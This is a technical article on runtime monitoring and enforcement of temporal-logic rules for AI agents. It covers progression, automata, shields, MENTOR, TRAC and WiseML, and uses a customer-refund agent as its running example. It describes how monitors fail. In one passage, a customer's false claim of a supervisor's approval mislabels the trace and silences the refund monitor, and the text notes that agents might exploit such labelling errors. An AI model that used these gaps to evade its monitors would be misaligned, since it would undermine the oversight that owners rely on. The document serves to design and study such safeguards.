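| φ W ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ W ψ)) |

The rules rewrite φ as φ′ after the first step of a trace, and the trace satisfies φ exactly when the rest of it satisfies φ′. The verdict is "violated" if the remaining formula is "false" and "satisfied" if it is "true".

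Here are the precedence and response rules on the refund conversation from the first section:

| Step | True proposition | What remains of precedence | What remains of response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | ¬refund W approval | □(refund → ◇confirmation) |
| 2 | (none) | ¬refund W approval | □(refund → ◇confirmation) |
| 3 | approval | true | □(refund → ◇confirmation) |
| 4 | refund | true | ◇confirmation ∧ □(refund → ◇confirmation) |
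| 5 | confirmation | true | □(refund → ◇confirmation) |

At step 1, approval is false and ¬refund is true, so the rule for W gives false ∨ (true ∧ (¬refund W approval)), which simplifies to the original formula. At step 3, approval is true, so the whole formula becomes true. If the agent had issued the refund at step 3 without approval, the rule would have given false ∨ (false ∧ …), which is false.

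The response formula keeps its □ throughout. The refund at step 4 adds the obligation ◇confirmation, and the confirmation at step 5 removes it. A second refund before the confirmation would add another copy of ◇confirmation. A simplifier deletes the copy because φ ∧ φ is equivalent to φ, so one confirmation meets the obligation for both refunds. Without simplification, the formula can keep growing during the run. Bauer and Falcone write that a few simplification rules normally prevent this.

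The remaining formulas correspond to the states of the automaton. In the response column, the shorter formula is state A and the longer one is state B.

### Automaton or progression?

Automata are more common for monitoring, but Alamdari and colleagues chose progression for TRAC, partly because it lets the owner add or remove rules during operation without recompiling an automaton. This is a real advantage over one large automaton that combines all the rules, but a small one if each rule has its own automaton, because then only the new rule needs compiling.

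Neither construction specifies how a rule added mid-conversation applies to earlier steps. Suppose the owner adds ¬refund W approval just before step 4 of the conversation above. The monitor for the new rule has no record of the approval at step 3, so it reports the refund as a violation. To avoid this, it has to replay the stored trace from the beginning.

Progression also makes verdicts easier to explain than an automaton does, because an automaton's states are only numbers unless a designer describes them. TRAC keeps a "witness", a list of the steps that changed the remaining formula. Each entry records the input, the output, the true propositions and the new formula. For an unapproved refund, the witness has one entry, the refund itself. The remaining formula also shows what the agent still has to do (here, ◇confirmation), and TRAC can use it to write a reminder into the agent's prompt.

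For short rules, automata and progression take similar amounts of computation. An automaton needs one table lookup per step. Progression has to rewrite the formula, but Xiao and colleagues note that the work per step doesn't depend on the length of the trace. Their system combines the two approaches. In theory each rule compiles to an automaton, but the program never builds the whole automaton. It stores the remaining formula in place of the current state and uses progression to compute the next one.

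Unlike the automaton of Bauer and colleagues, progression can reach its verdict late or not at all. Its rewriting rules work on the written form of the formula and do not check whether any continuation of the trace could still satisfy or violate it. Bauer and Falcone give the example XX true, which every trace satisfies. Progression rewrites it to X true after one step and reaches "true" only after a second. It may never recognize more complicated formulas of this kind. An earlier version of the paper (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) stated that progression always gives the three-valued verdict, but the 2016 version proves only that its "violated" and "satisfied" verdicts are correct. Bauer and Falcone consider the exceptions mostly theoretical because they found none among the thousands of formulas they generated for their experiments.

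Conflicts between rules may be a more common cause of late verdicts. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) describes a booking process with two rules: a customer who has paid must eventually get a ticket, and nobody may both get a ticket and cancel. If a customer pays and then cancels, the two rules can no longer both be satisfied, but neither has been broken by itself. Separate monitors report nothing until the process ends without a ticket. An automaton for all the rules together reports the violation when the customer cancels.

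Applying progression to the combined rules does not reliably solve the problem. After the cancellation, the remaining formula contains ◇ticket ∧ ¬◇ticket, and the monitor reports a violation only if its simplifier detects the contradiction. Xiao and colleagues test their rules for conflicts in advance by checking whether some run satisfies all of them, but the booking rules would pass this test because a customer can pay and collect the ticket. An owner who wants to detect such conflicts early needs the combined automaton, which makes the rules somewhat harder to change and explain.

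### Which patterns can a monitor decide?

The two constructions differ in speed and convenience, but neither can give a final verdict unless some finite run is enough to determine whether the pattern holds.

A single refund to the wrong card permanently violates an absence rule against such refunds. No finite run can establish that the rule is satisfied, because the next refund could still go to the wrong card. The same holds for universality. A finite run can, however, establish that a precedence rule is either violated or satisfied. The rule is permanently violated if a refund comes before any approval, and permanently satisfied if an approval comes first.

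While a run may continue, a three-valued monitor always returns "undecided" for a global response rule such as rule 3, even if the agent has issued a thousand refunds and confirmed none of them. As the first section explained, no finite run can violate the rule for good. No finite run can satisfy it for good either, because the agent could issue a refund at the next step and never send another confirmation.

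Bauer and colleagues call a formula monitorable if every finite run has some continuation that leads to a final verdict. They applied this definition to the online collection of real specifications behind the pattern catalog. Of the 447 entries it then had, 108 were labeled "LTL", and 97 of those were usable formulas. Of the 97, 54 (56%) were monitorable. For the other 43 (44 elsewhere in the paper), the monitor had only one state, "undecided". Most of these are probably global response rules, since response was the most common pattern in the 1999 survey.

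All safety properties are monitorable, and so are some other formulas. For example, ¬refund U approval is not a safety property, but the three-state precedence automaton monitors it. A monitor may never reach a verdict, even for a monitorable formula. The precedence monitor stays undecided throughout a run with no refund and no approval.

### Getting a verdict on a response rule

The limit on response depends on treating the run as if it could continue forever. Xiao and colleagues drop this assumption by using LTLf, the finite-trace version of LTL from De Giacomo and Vardi (2013). Its operators cover only the steps up to the last one, so every rule is either true or false once the session has ended. Before Xiao and colleagues' program counts an outstanding response rule as failed, it sends the agent a message asking for the missing response.

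This remedy requires someone to define when a session ends. The end is obvious for a phone call, but if a customer can reopen a chat next week, the owner might define the session as ending when the ticket closes.

Moving to finite traces can also change the meaning of X. In LTLf, X φ is false at the last step, because there is no next step at which φ could be true. A conversation that ends with a properly approved refund therefore violates the previous section's rule requiring a fresh approval for every further refund, □(refund → X(¬refund W approval)). Replacing X with a second operator, "weak next", fixes this because weak next is true at the last step, whatever formula it applies to.

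The end-of-session check comes too late for an owner who wants to know during the conversation which customers are waiting for a confirmation. De Giacomo and colleagues use four verdicts for this purpose. "Permanently satisfied" and "permanently violated" mean that no finite continuation can change the result. The undecided cases are divided in two according to what would happen if the run stopped now. A rule is "currently met" if the run would satisfy it and "currently unmet" if the run would violate it. On the refund conversation, the three-valued and four-valued verdicts are:

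| Step | True proposition | Precedence, three values | Precedence, four values | Response, three values | Response, four values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | request | undecided | currently met | undecided | currently met |
| 2 | (none) | undecided | currently met | undecided | currently met |
| 3 | approval | satisfied | permanently satisfied | undecided | currently met |
| 4 | refund | satisfied | permanently satisfied | undecided | currently unmet |
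| 5 | confirmation | satisfied | permanently satisfied | undecided | currently met |

De Giacomo and colleagues proved that a single automaton can give all four verdicts if each of its states has one of four "colors". For response, state A is "currently met" and state B is "currently unmet", so minimization no longer merges them. The four verdicts also distinguish weak until (W) from strong until (U). Before any approval or refund, ¬refund W approval is currently met and ¬refund U approval is currently unmet.

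"Currently unmet" is not evidence of misbehavior, since every refund puts rule 3 in this condition until the confirmation goes out. What the owner usually objects to is a long wait, and for that the rule needs a deadline. "A confirmation within two steps of the refund" is

□(refund → (confirmation ∨ X confirmation ∨ XX confirmation)).

Call this rule D. Progression shows the deadline approaching when a refund receives no confirmation:

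| Step | What remains |
|---|---|
| The refund | (confirmation ∨ X confirmation) ∧ D |
| One step later, no confirmation | confirmation ∧ D |
| Two steps later, no confirmation | false |

D is a safety property, so even a three-valued monitor can report its violation. But the automaton is larger, with k + 2 states for a deadline of k steps, because it has to track how many steps are left.

A step has no fixed duration, however. In the system by Xiao and colleagues, X refers to the agent's next action, whether that comes a second or a day later. To express a deadline such as "within 24 hours", the labelling function could check a clock and make a proposition "overdue" true when the time has run out. The rule then becomes an absence rule, □¬overdue. Bauer and colleagues also construct monitors for a version of the logic that includes real time.

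### Scopes can delay the verdict

A scope can postpone a verdict even for absence, as the previous section noted for the rule "no refunds while a fraud check is open". Progression shows why. As before, Q opens the check, R clears it and P is a refund. Suppose that the check opens at step 1, the agent issues a refund at step 2, and the check clears at step 3. With the scope "between Q and R", the rule is

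□((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ ◇R) → (¬P U R)).

After step 1, progression adds the obligation ◇R → (¬P U R), which means that if the check ever clears, no refund may come before then. The refund at step 2 makes ¬P U R false and leaves ¬◇R, which means the check must never clear. It might still never clear, so the verdict is "undecided". The monitor reports the violation at step 3, when R arrives.

With the scope "after Q until R", the rule is □((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬P W R)). Step 1 adds the obligation ¬P W R. The refund at step 2 makes the obligation false, and the monitor reports the violation at once.

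The delay can also mislead readers of the report. Under the "between" rule, clearing the check triggers the verdict, and a fraud analyst who did nothing wrong may have cleared it. TRAC's witness includes the refund as an earlier entry because it changed the remaining formula, but a report that names only the last step would point to the analyst.

### What TRAC's verdicts guarantee

Alamdari and colleagues prove a soundness theorem for TRAC. Suppose that the labelling function is perfect, meaning that it never assigns a wrong proposition and never leaves out a relevant one. Then, for any LTL formula ψ and any finite history of inputs and outputs,

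- if TRAC reports "violated", no continuation of the history satisfies ψ,
- if TRAC reports "satisfied", no continuation of the history violates ψ.

The proof relies on Bauer and Falcone's result that the final verdicts of progression are correct. The theorem does not guarantee that TRAC reports every violation, because progression can miss some.

The condition of perfect labels is demanding when a language model does the labelling. Suppose that a customer writes "your supervisor already approved this", and the labelling function records an approval. The precedence formula becomes "true" and stays true, so TRAC will not report any refund for the rest of the run. If the function instead misses a real approval, the next refund makes the formula permanently false. (A later section examines labelling errors and how an agent might exploit them.)

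Partly for this reason, Alamdari and colleagues also describe a variant that restarts with the original formula after every final verdict. This works well for an absence rule because the monitor can count each misdirected refund, and one labelling error does not end the monitoring. For precedence, the restart changes the rule. In the trace "request, approval, refund", the approval produces the verdict "satisfied", the monitor restarts with ¬refund W approval, and the refund at the next step counts as a violation. Under this variant, a refund is acceptable only at the same step as an approval. An owner could avoid the problem by restarting only after violations, or by using a proposition "approved" that stays true from the approval onward.

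## What can a monitor do to prevent a violation?

The monitors in the previous section report violations. Preventing them requires an enforcer, a monitor that also blocks or replaces actions. When a language-model agent writes a tool call, a surrounding program runs it, so the enforcer can first check the call against the rule's automaton or formula. If the call would make the verdict "violated", the enforcer can block or replace it.

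### Ways to intervene

| Intervention | What the enforcer does about an unapproved refund | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | Ends the conversation | The power to stop the agent, and a task that can safely stay half done |
| Block and ask again | Discards the call and waits for another | Time to wait, and an agent that eventually proposes something permitted |
| Substitute an action | Runs a permitted call instead, such as a request for approval | A suitable permitted action |
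| Give feedback | Tells the agent which rule the call would break and what is missing | An agent that can act on the message |
| Hand over to a person | Sends the refund to a supervisor | An available person, and a decision about what happens in the meantime |

An enforcer can combine different interventions by assigning one to each rule, as the system by Xiao and colleagues does. Its default is to block the call, but a rule can have it run a safe call instead or pass the decision to a person. The model then receives a message with the rule's identifier, a short explanation and, where possible, the action to take next.

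A blocked call also has to stay out of the trace. If the enforcer recorded it as a refund, ¬refund W approval would be false for the rest of the run, although no money had moved. Xiao and colleagues' program therefore removes a rejected call from the trace. It cannot remove a call that has already run. It can hide the result from the agent but cannot undo what the tool did.

Some systems cannot wait for a new proposal. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) built enforcers for hardware, such as a traffic light controller that has to show some combination of lights at every step. Their enforcer can't stop the controller or delay its output, so it corrects the output within the same step. If the controller gives both roads a green light, the enforcer can turn both red. A customer in a chat can usually wait a few seconds, so blocking and feedback are practical there.

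Whatever the intervention, the enforcer has to observe every action that the rule covers, and the agent must not be able to change the enforcer's state. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) illustrates the first requirement with a rule against sending messages after reading a file. A program may have many ways to send a message, some of them well hidden, and the definition of "send" has to include them all. Likewise, if the refund agent can also pay customers through a "goodwill credit" tool, the owner has to decide whether "refund" covers that tool.

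### What stopping a run can enforce

Schneider also worked out what an enforcer can achieve if all it can do is watch a run and stop it before a forbidden step. Such an enforcer can enforce only safety properties. The argument rests on three facts about its test for acceptable runs:

1. The test judges each run by itself, because the enforcer sees only the current run.
2. If the test rejects a finite run, it also rejects every continuation. The run might end at any moment, so the enforcer cannot rely on a later step to put things right.
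3. If the test rejects an infinite run, it already rejects some finite part of it, because the enforcer has to stop the run at a particular step.

Together these amount to the first section's definition of a safety property, under which every violation becomes final at some identifiable point. With global scope, absence, universality and precedence are safety properties, but response is not.

Suppose the agent has issued a refund but not yet sent the confirmation. If the run ends here, the agent has violated rule 3, so stopping it would only make the violation certain. To exclude this outcome, the enforcer would have to forbid refunds altogether. That stricter rule guarantees rule 3, but it also excludes the compliant run "refund, confirmation" and makes the agent useless. Schneider notes more generally that a stricter safety property can stand in for a requirement, at the risk of forbidding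 acceptable runs.

An example from the same paper is close to the response pattern. After a customer pays, the only action the seller may take is to deliver the service. An enforcer can block every other action, but the seller can still keep the money and do nothing.

An enforcer cannot guarantee even all safety properties, because it does not control everything that can violate them. Schneider's example is the rule that nobody may have to wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. Stopping the program does not enforce this rule, because time keeps passing. If the limit is a number of execution steps, stopping the program works, because no further steps occur. Similarly, an enforcer can keep the agent from taking more than two steps without sending the confirmation, but it cannot keep a 24-hour deadline from passing. In either case, the customer may get no confirmation. The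 enforcer also cannot prevent a crash of the logging service, which would violate the universality rule that logging is always on.

An enforcer that can insert its own actions could, for example, send the confirmation itself after a refund. This is easy if the required response is a standard email, but harder if it must answer the customer's complaint.

### Why checking the next action is not enough

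For rule 2, the enforcer only needs to check the proposed call, because the agent can always comply by not issuing a refund. In other cases, an action that breaks no rule can make a later violation unavoidable.

Take a cart that moves along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step it can lower its speed by one, keep it or raise it by one, and it then moves that many cells. The rule is □¬collision. The cart has speed 2 and 5 free cells ahead when it decides to accelerate:

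| Step | New speed | Free cells before the move | Free cells after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | collision |

The cart brakes as hard as it can from step 2 onward. But from speed 3 it still travels 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 cells, and only 2 are free. An enforcer that checks only the next move accepts the first two steps, since neither causes a collision. At step 3 it has no safe move to substitute, because the lowest speed available is 1. The last chance to prevent the collision was at step 1.

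A cart at speed v needs v(v − 1)/2 free cells to stop. Before it accelerates to speed 3, it needs 6 free cells, 3 for the move itself and 3 for braking. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) give the similar example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it gets there.

The refund agent can get into a similar position. Suppose it must confirm every refund in its very next action, □(refund → X confirmation), and must not write to the customer while a fraud check is open, □(check → ¬confirmation). Issuing a refund while a check is open breaks neither rule. But if the check is still open at the next step, a confirmation breaks the fraud-check rule and any other action breaks the confirmation rule.

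Even a monitor with a combined automaton for both rules reports "undecided" after this refund, because the check might clear in time. That depends on the fraud department, so an enforcer can guarantee compliance only by blocking the refund.

### Shields

A shield is an enforcer computed in advance so that every action it permits leaves the agent a way to keep complying. The computation treats the run as a game between the agent and its environment, which includes everything the agent does not control. Alshiekh and colleagues construct the game from two automata, one representing the rule and the other representing what the environment can do. Each state of the game combines one state from each automaton. At each step, the environment chooses what the agent observes, and then the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if it never violates the rule.

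The next task is to find the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can win whatever the environment does. A standard method starts with all states that do not violate the rule. It removes every state in which the environment can leave the agent without an action that stays in the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. For the cart at speeds up to 3:

- Round 1 removes speed 2 with no free cells and speed 3 with 0 or 1 free cells, because even the slowest move causes a collision.
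- Round 2 removes speed 3 with 2 free cells, because the slowest move leads to speed 2 with no free cells.
- Round 3 removes nothing.

The shield permits exactly those actions that lead to a state in the winning region. For the cart with speed 2 and 5 free cells, it forbids accelerating. By construction, it always permits at least one action. It forbids an action only if taking it would let the environment force a violation.

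Alshiekh and colleagues give a larger example, a hot water tank that holds 100 liters and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 liters flow in per second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 liters flow out per second at all times. After each switch, the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds. The safety game solved to compute the shield has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve above 93 liters, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 liters while nothing flows out.

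A shield can act before or after the agent chooses. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if necessary, so it also works with an agent that has finished training and knows nothing about the shield. The agent can submit a ranking of actions, and the shield then takes the highest-ranked one that it permits. (The next section covers how shields affect training.)

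Bloem and colleagues tested their method on the first ten formulas in the pattern catalog, which cover absence and existence ("P happens at least once") in all five scopes. For absence, the computation took at most 0.34 seconds. In the scopes where existence is a liveness property, they added a deadline to turn it into a safety property. Long deadlines can make the computation slow. For existence in the scope "after Q until R", it took 5.4 seconds with a deadline of 12 steps and 377 seconds with a deadline of 16.

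### What a shield has to know about the environment

A shield's protection depends on its model of the environment, which Alshiekh and colleagues call an abstraction. The model has to allow for everything the real environment can do, but it can leave out probabilities and details that are irrelevant to the rule. The cart's shield needs a model that includes how fast the cart can brake and where the wall is, but not what the cart is carrying.

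Suppose the model is wrong because the floor is wet and the brakes fail for one step. At speed 3 with 3 free cells, the shield classifies the cart as safe. The cart then moves 3 cells instead of 2, reaches the wall at speed 3, and cannot avoid a collision at the next step. In the game by Alshiekh and colleagues, any behavior that the abstraction excludes counts as a win for the agent, so the shield is not designed to handle it. After such behavior occurs, the shield permits every action. The designer could use this event to trigger an alarm that stops the run or calls a person.

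A model that allows for too much makes the shield stricter than necessary. If the designer assumes that the brakes may fail at any step, the guarantee holds on wet floors too, but the shield forbids speeds that would be safe on dry floors.

*Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys ways to relax these demands. A probabilistic shield blocks an action if the probability of staying within the rule falls below a threshold, so the agent can take some risk but is no longer certain to follow the rule. In a large environment, a shield takes a long time to compute and a lot of storage, so some shields analyze only the next few steps while the agent is running. This analysis has no guaranteed time limit, so it suits agents that can wait for the result.

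For the refund agent's rules 1 and 2, the model needs almost no detail, because the agent can always comply by not issuing a refund, whatever supervisors decide or customers write. The model needs more detail when compliance depends on someone else, as with the fraud check.

### Enforcing a response

Blocking actions cannot by itself enforce rule 3, because no single action violates it. Adding a deadline makes the rule enforceable in principle. Xiao and colleagues set the deadline at the next step, with rules of the form □(P → X S), where S is a tool call. After P, their enforcer asks the agent to call S next and rejects everything else. A shield can force a reinforcement learning agent to take a particular action if the agent must choose from a fixed list, by removing every other action. A language model, however, may keep proposing calls that the enforcer rejects, or end the session without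 calling S.

Strict deadlines also prevent harmless detours, such as answering a customer's question before sending the confirmation. The method in *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems for reinforcement learning agents that sample their actions from learned probabilities. It can enforce any LTL requirement, including a response rule without a deadline, as long as the agent starts from a state where compliance is possible.

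The method solves a game and summarizes the solution in a strategy template, which marks three kinds of action:

- Unsafe actions, which the agent must never take.
- Co-live actions, which the agent must eventually stop taking.
- Live groups. If the agent keeps reaching states where an action from the group is available, it has to keep taking such actions.

For rule 3, sending the confirmation would form a live group in the states where a refund is unconfirmed. The shield counts how often the agent has passed up the opportunity and raises the probability of the live action accordingly. If μ is the agent's original probability for the live action, the shield changes it to

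μ + γ · count

and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number γ controls how strongly the shield intervenes. It sets the probability of an unsafe action to 0 and lowers that of a co-live action each time the agent takes it.

Suppose that an agent with an unconfirmed refund sends the confirmation with probability 0.1 and does something else with probability 0.9, and that γ is 0.2. After k missed opportunities, the probability of a confirmation is (0.1 + 0.2k)/(1 + 0.2k):

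| Missed opportunities | Probability of a confirmation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.55 |
| 20 | 0.82 |

The shield also removes any action whose probability has fallen to a fixed threshold or below. With a threshold of 0.1, it removes the alternatives after 40 missed opportunities and the confirmation becomes certain, so the agent cannot postpone it indefinitely. A smaller γ keeps the agent's behavior closer to what it learned but lengthens the wait.

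Like other shields, this one needs a model of the environment. The model has to show which states each action can lead to, but not how likely they are.

### Strategy templates for language-model agents

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) adapts strategy templates to language-model agents that follow a written manual. In its main example, a user wants to travel from Toronto to Chicago in business class and gives no urgent reason. The manual requires the agent to check the distance before any booking. It forbids flights for distances under 500 km and allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat.

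For this route, the order of events gives three formulas:

- ¬(train ∨ flight) W distance_checked. No booking may happen until the agent has checked the distance. This is precedence.
- □(short → □¬flight). After a result under 500 km, the agent may not book a flight. This is absence after an event.
- ◇(train_ok ∨ flight_ok). A booking eventually succeeds. An agent that checked the distance and stopped would satisfy the other two formulas but not this one.

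The booking formula creates what Anand and colleagues call an open duty, an obligation the agent has not yet fulfilled. The duty begins with the user's request, so the formula works like a response rule triggered by that request.

MENTOR turns the formulas into a game whose states record what the rest of the run must satisfy, much as progression does. The environment chooses the results of tool calls. In each state, the template marks which calls are unsafe and which advance an open duty. The call "done" ends the session.

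| Situation | Unsafe calls | A call that advances the duty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has not checked the distance | book_train, book_flight, done | check_distance |
| The distance is under 500 km | book_flight, done | book_train |
| The distance is 500 km or more | done | book_flight |
| The flight booking has succeeded | (none) | done |

Checking the distance counts as progress even though it books nothing, because no booking can happen without it. In the example, the agent needs five calls before it can finish:

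| Step | Proposed call | What MENTOR does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book a train | Blocks it and suggests checking the distance |
| 2 | Book a flight | Blocks it for the same reason |
| 3 | Check the distance | Runs it; the result is 700 km and the booking is still open |
| 4 | Book a flight in business class | Blocks it and suggests the same flight in economy |
| 5 | Book a flight in economy | Runs it; the booking succeeds and the duty ends |

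The template alone would have accepted step 4, because it checks only tool names and booking a flight is progress toward fulfilling the duty. A separate solver checks each call's arguments against the manual and looks for permitted values if the check fails. MENTOR also keeps a separate record for each route, so a distance check from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

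MENTOR lets calls run if they are safe, even if they do not advance a duty. If the agent checks the same distance twice, MENTOR adds a reminder of the open duty to the result. The shield for reinforcement learning agents also leaves the agent free to choose when to act.

MENTOR can deliver its decisions in two ways. The prompt shield adds them to the text that the agent reads after a tool call, so it depends on the agent following advice. The token shield acts while the model writes. Language models write text in small pieces called tokens and assign a probability to each possible next token. The token shield sets the probability to 0 for tokens that can lead only to unsafe tool names, and raises it for tokens that continue an advancing call. The increase grows the longer the agent puts off the call. The token shield needs access to the model's token probabilities, which providers of commercial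 models often do not give.

Anand and colleagues include advice because agents often stall without it. They also ran the travel task with AgentSpec, an enforcer that applies fixed rules. It blocked the business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest an alternative, and five runs ended without any flight. (A later section gives MENTOR's results across several benchmarks.)

### Refusing to end the session

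A simpler way to enforce a response is to let the agent act freely and intervene only when it tries to finish. Xiao and colleagues' program then sends a message requesting every missing response. MENTOR gives advice along the way and also rejects the call "done" while a duty is unfulfilled.

A monitor that refuses to end the session while duties are open needs only a record of those duties, not a game or a model of the environment. This may be enough for rule 3, where the missing action is a single message, though the customer may have to wait until the end of the conversation for it. If the missing action has prerequisites, naming it doesn't tell the agent what to do next. For example, if an agent tries to finish without booking the trip, the monitor needs to tell it to check the distance first.

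Neither approach can guarantee that the duty is ever fulfilled. MENTOR treats a call as safe if the run can still be completed compliantly, but a booking system that rejects every request can keep the duty open indefinitely. To avoid trapping the agent in such a run, MENTOR stops refusing "done" after a preset number of calls, and the agent can then leave with the duty unfulfilled. In tests on one benchmark, the limit was 25 calls out of a maximum of 40.

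An owner can reduce the need for such a limit by writing an acceptable way out into the rule. In MENTOR, a failed tool call does not end a duty, so any alternative has to appear in the formula. For the refund agent, it could be

□(refund → ◇(confirmation ∨ handover)).

If the email system is down, the agent can then hand the case to a person and end the session without breaking the rule. Both actions have to be tool calls, because MENTOR does not check what the agent writes to the customer as ordinary text.

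## What happens when a reinforcement learning agent trains under pattern monitors?

A reinforcement learning agent learns what actions do by trying them, and some may be harmful. During training, a monitor can block harmful actions. It can also subtract reward when the agent proposes one, so that the agent learns to stop proposing them. *A Runtime Monitoring Framework to Enforce Invariants on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Mallozzi, Castellano and colleagues, 2019) combines both methods in a framework called WiseML. The paper is an early study of a learning agent under the same four patterns covered here.

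### How WiseML works

WiseML sits between the agent and its environment. At each step:

1. A perception component turns the raw observation into propositions, such as "there is a door in front of the agent". This is the labelling function.
2. The agent proposes an action.
3. A "meta-monitor" switches on every monitor whose context applies. A context is a condition such as "the agent is near water", and it does the job of a scope.
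4. Each active monitor checks the proposed action against its rule.
5. WiseML runs the action or a replacement, and adjusts the reward.

The designer sets each monitor to either shaping mode, where it changes only the reward, or enforcing mode, where it also blocks the agent's proposed action. After a block, WiseML runs the designer's chosen replacement or, if there is none, requests another action from the agent.

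Unlike a shield, WiseML has no model of the environment and checks only the next action. *Keeping Intelligence under Control* (Mallozzi, Pelliccione and Menghi, 2018), an earlier proposal for WiseML, described monitors that would estimate how far away a violation is and whether the agent can still avoid it. Checking only the next action is enough to keep an agent out of water in the test environment, because an agent facing water can always turn or wait.

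That environment is a grid with two rooms. The agent starts in one corner and has to pass through a door to reach a goal in the opposite corner. It can move forward, turn left or right, wait, or "toggle", which opens a door or flips a light switch. Water covers a quarter of the free cells, and the agent dies if it steps on any. It cannot see the water in the next room until it turns on the light.

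Mallozzi and colleagues wrote five rules for this agent. The formulas below are theirs, with readable names for the propositions.

| Pattern | Rule | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | Near water, the agent never steps onto it | near_water → □¬step_on_water |
| Universality | Near a light switch, the light is on | switch → □light_on |
| Precedence | At a door, the light goes on before the agent enters | door → □(¬enter W light_on) |
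| Response | Near a switch, if the light is off, the agent toggles it | switch → □(light_off → ◇toggle) |
| Response | At a door, if it is closed, the agent opens it | door → □(closed → ◇toggle) |

All five monitors were in enforcing mode. For the two response rules, the replacement action was "toggle".

### What the monitors changed

The experiment compared an agent inside WiseML with one that used the same learning algorithm without monitors. Each agent trained 10 times in each of 150 random environments, 30 for each of five grid sizes, for a total of 3,000 runs. Both agents earned 10 points for reaching the goal, and lost 10 for dying and 0.005 for each step. The monitored agent also lost 0.1 for each violation it attempted.

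A run counted as converged when the agent reached the goal in a stable number of steps over several consecutive episodes, with a positive average reward and a small error in its reward predictions. The step limit per run ranged from 490,000 on the smallest grid to 2.25 million on the largest.

| Grid | Converged with monitors | Converged without | Faster with monitors | Deaths per run without monitors |
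|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 96% | 78% | 46% | 4,484 |
| 9 × 9 | 91% | 48% | 39% | 8,302 |
| 11 × 11 | 81% | 33% | 42% | 5,970 |
| 13 × 13 | 55% | 9% | 41% | 2,664 |
| 15 × 15 | 66% | 2% | 55% | 3,053 |

The last two columns cover only runs that converged. The monitored agent never died. In one run that Mallozzi and colleagues plotted, the unmonitored agent kept dying long after it converged.

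Mallozzi and colleagues assumed that the perception component made no mistakes, and a monitor that recognizes every water cell and blocks every step onto one prevents all drownings by design. The absence of deaths therefore shows that the program worked, but we can infer little from it about a robot whose camera sometimes mistakes water for floor.

The convergence figures are more informative, but it is hard to tell what caused them. The monitored agent had three advantages at once:

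- It lost points for bad proposals, so it had more feedback to learn from.
- It could not drown, so its episodes lasted longer and it had more chances to find the goal.
- The response monitors turned on the light and opened the door for it.

No run tested reward shaping or blocking alone. The help with lights and doors may matter most. Mallozzi and colleagues describe their rules as unrelated to the agent's task, but they also call turning on the light an implicit sub-goal, and the agent cannot reach the goal without passing the door. In their survey of enforcement methods, Könighofer and colleagues note that enforcing safety during learning can improve performance when the safety rules and the task are aligned. The rules and the task were clearly aligned here. A rule that forbids a shortcut might slow the agent down instead.

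The 55% figure for the largest grid also rests on very little data, because only six of the 300 unmonitored runs (2%) converged there.

The monitors were active only in training, and nobody tested the trained agent without them. The agent had lost just 0.1 points for each attempt to step into water, the same as for taking 20 steps, and had never received the 10-point penalty for drowning. It may therefore have learned only a mild aversion to water. Mallozzi and colleagues intended the monitors to stay on after training, which would make this less of a problem.

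### Do the monitors match the printed formulas?

Mallozzi and colleagues left generating monitors automatically from rules to future work. Their monitors were therefore not guaranteed to check what their formulas specified, and in several places the two differ.

One difference concerns the context. An LTL formula describes a run from its first step, and only a temporal operator such as □ makes it refer to later steps. In the formula near_water → □¬step_on_water, the context stands outside the □, so it matters only whether the agent is near water at step 1. If it starts elsewhere, the formula is true even if the agent drowns at step 10. If it starts near water, the ban applies for the whole run. The meta-monitor instead checks the context again and again during the run, which corresponds to

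□(near_water → ¬step_on_water).

The same correction does not fix the universality rule. The light is off at the start, so □(switch → light_on) is false as soon as the agent detects the switch, before it can use it. Blocking an action cannot prevent this, because light_on describes the room, not the action. Mallozzi and colleagues report that the agent never violated its rules, so this monitor presumably checked a weaker condition.

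Unlike the catalog's precedence formula, the precedence rule has a □ in front of the W formula. It is printed as □(¬B W A), where A is the event that should come first and B is the event that should not occur before A. An earlier section stated that this is equivalent to □(B → A). The proof in both directions follows.

Suppose □(¬B W A) is true and B happens at step i. Then ¬B W A is true at step i, so either B never happens from step i onward, or A happens at some step j ≥ i and B does not happen at any step from i through j − 1. Since B happens at step i, the first case is impossible, and so is any j > i in the second. So j = i, and A is true at the same step as B.

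Now suppose □(B → A) is true, and take any step i. If B never happens from step i onward, ¬B W A is true at step i. Otherwise, let j be the first step from i onward at which B happens. A is also true at step j, and B does not happen from step i until step j, so ¬B W A is true at step i. Since i could be any step, □(¬B W A) is true.

WiseML's "precedence" is therefore a universality rule. It says that the light is on whenever the agent enters a room. For this purpose it is better than true precedence, because the toggle action can also turn the light off:

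light on, light off, enter.

True precedence, ¬enter W light_on, accepts this trace because the light was on at some point before the agent entered, even though the agent walks into a dark room where it cannot see the water. The printed formula rejects the trace.

Mallozzi and colleagues write that the monitor checks that A became true in the past, which would be true precedence. In their diagram, however, the monitor waits for B, checks A, and then resets. It has no state that records an earlier A, so it fits the universality reading. For a refund agent, this design would work only if the labelling function kept "approved" true after the approval.

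The response rules changed too. The printed formula lets the agent open the door at any later time, but the monitor forces it to do so at the next step:

□(closed → X toggle).

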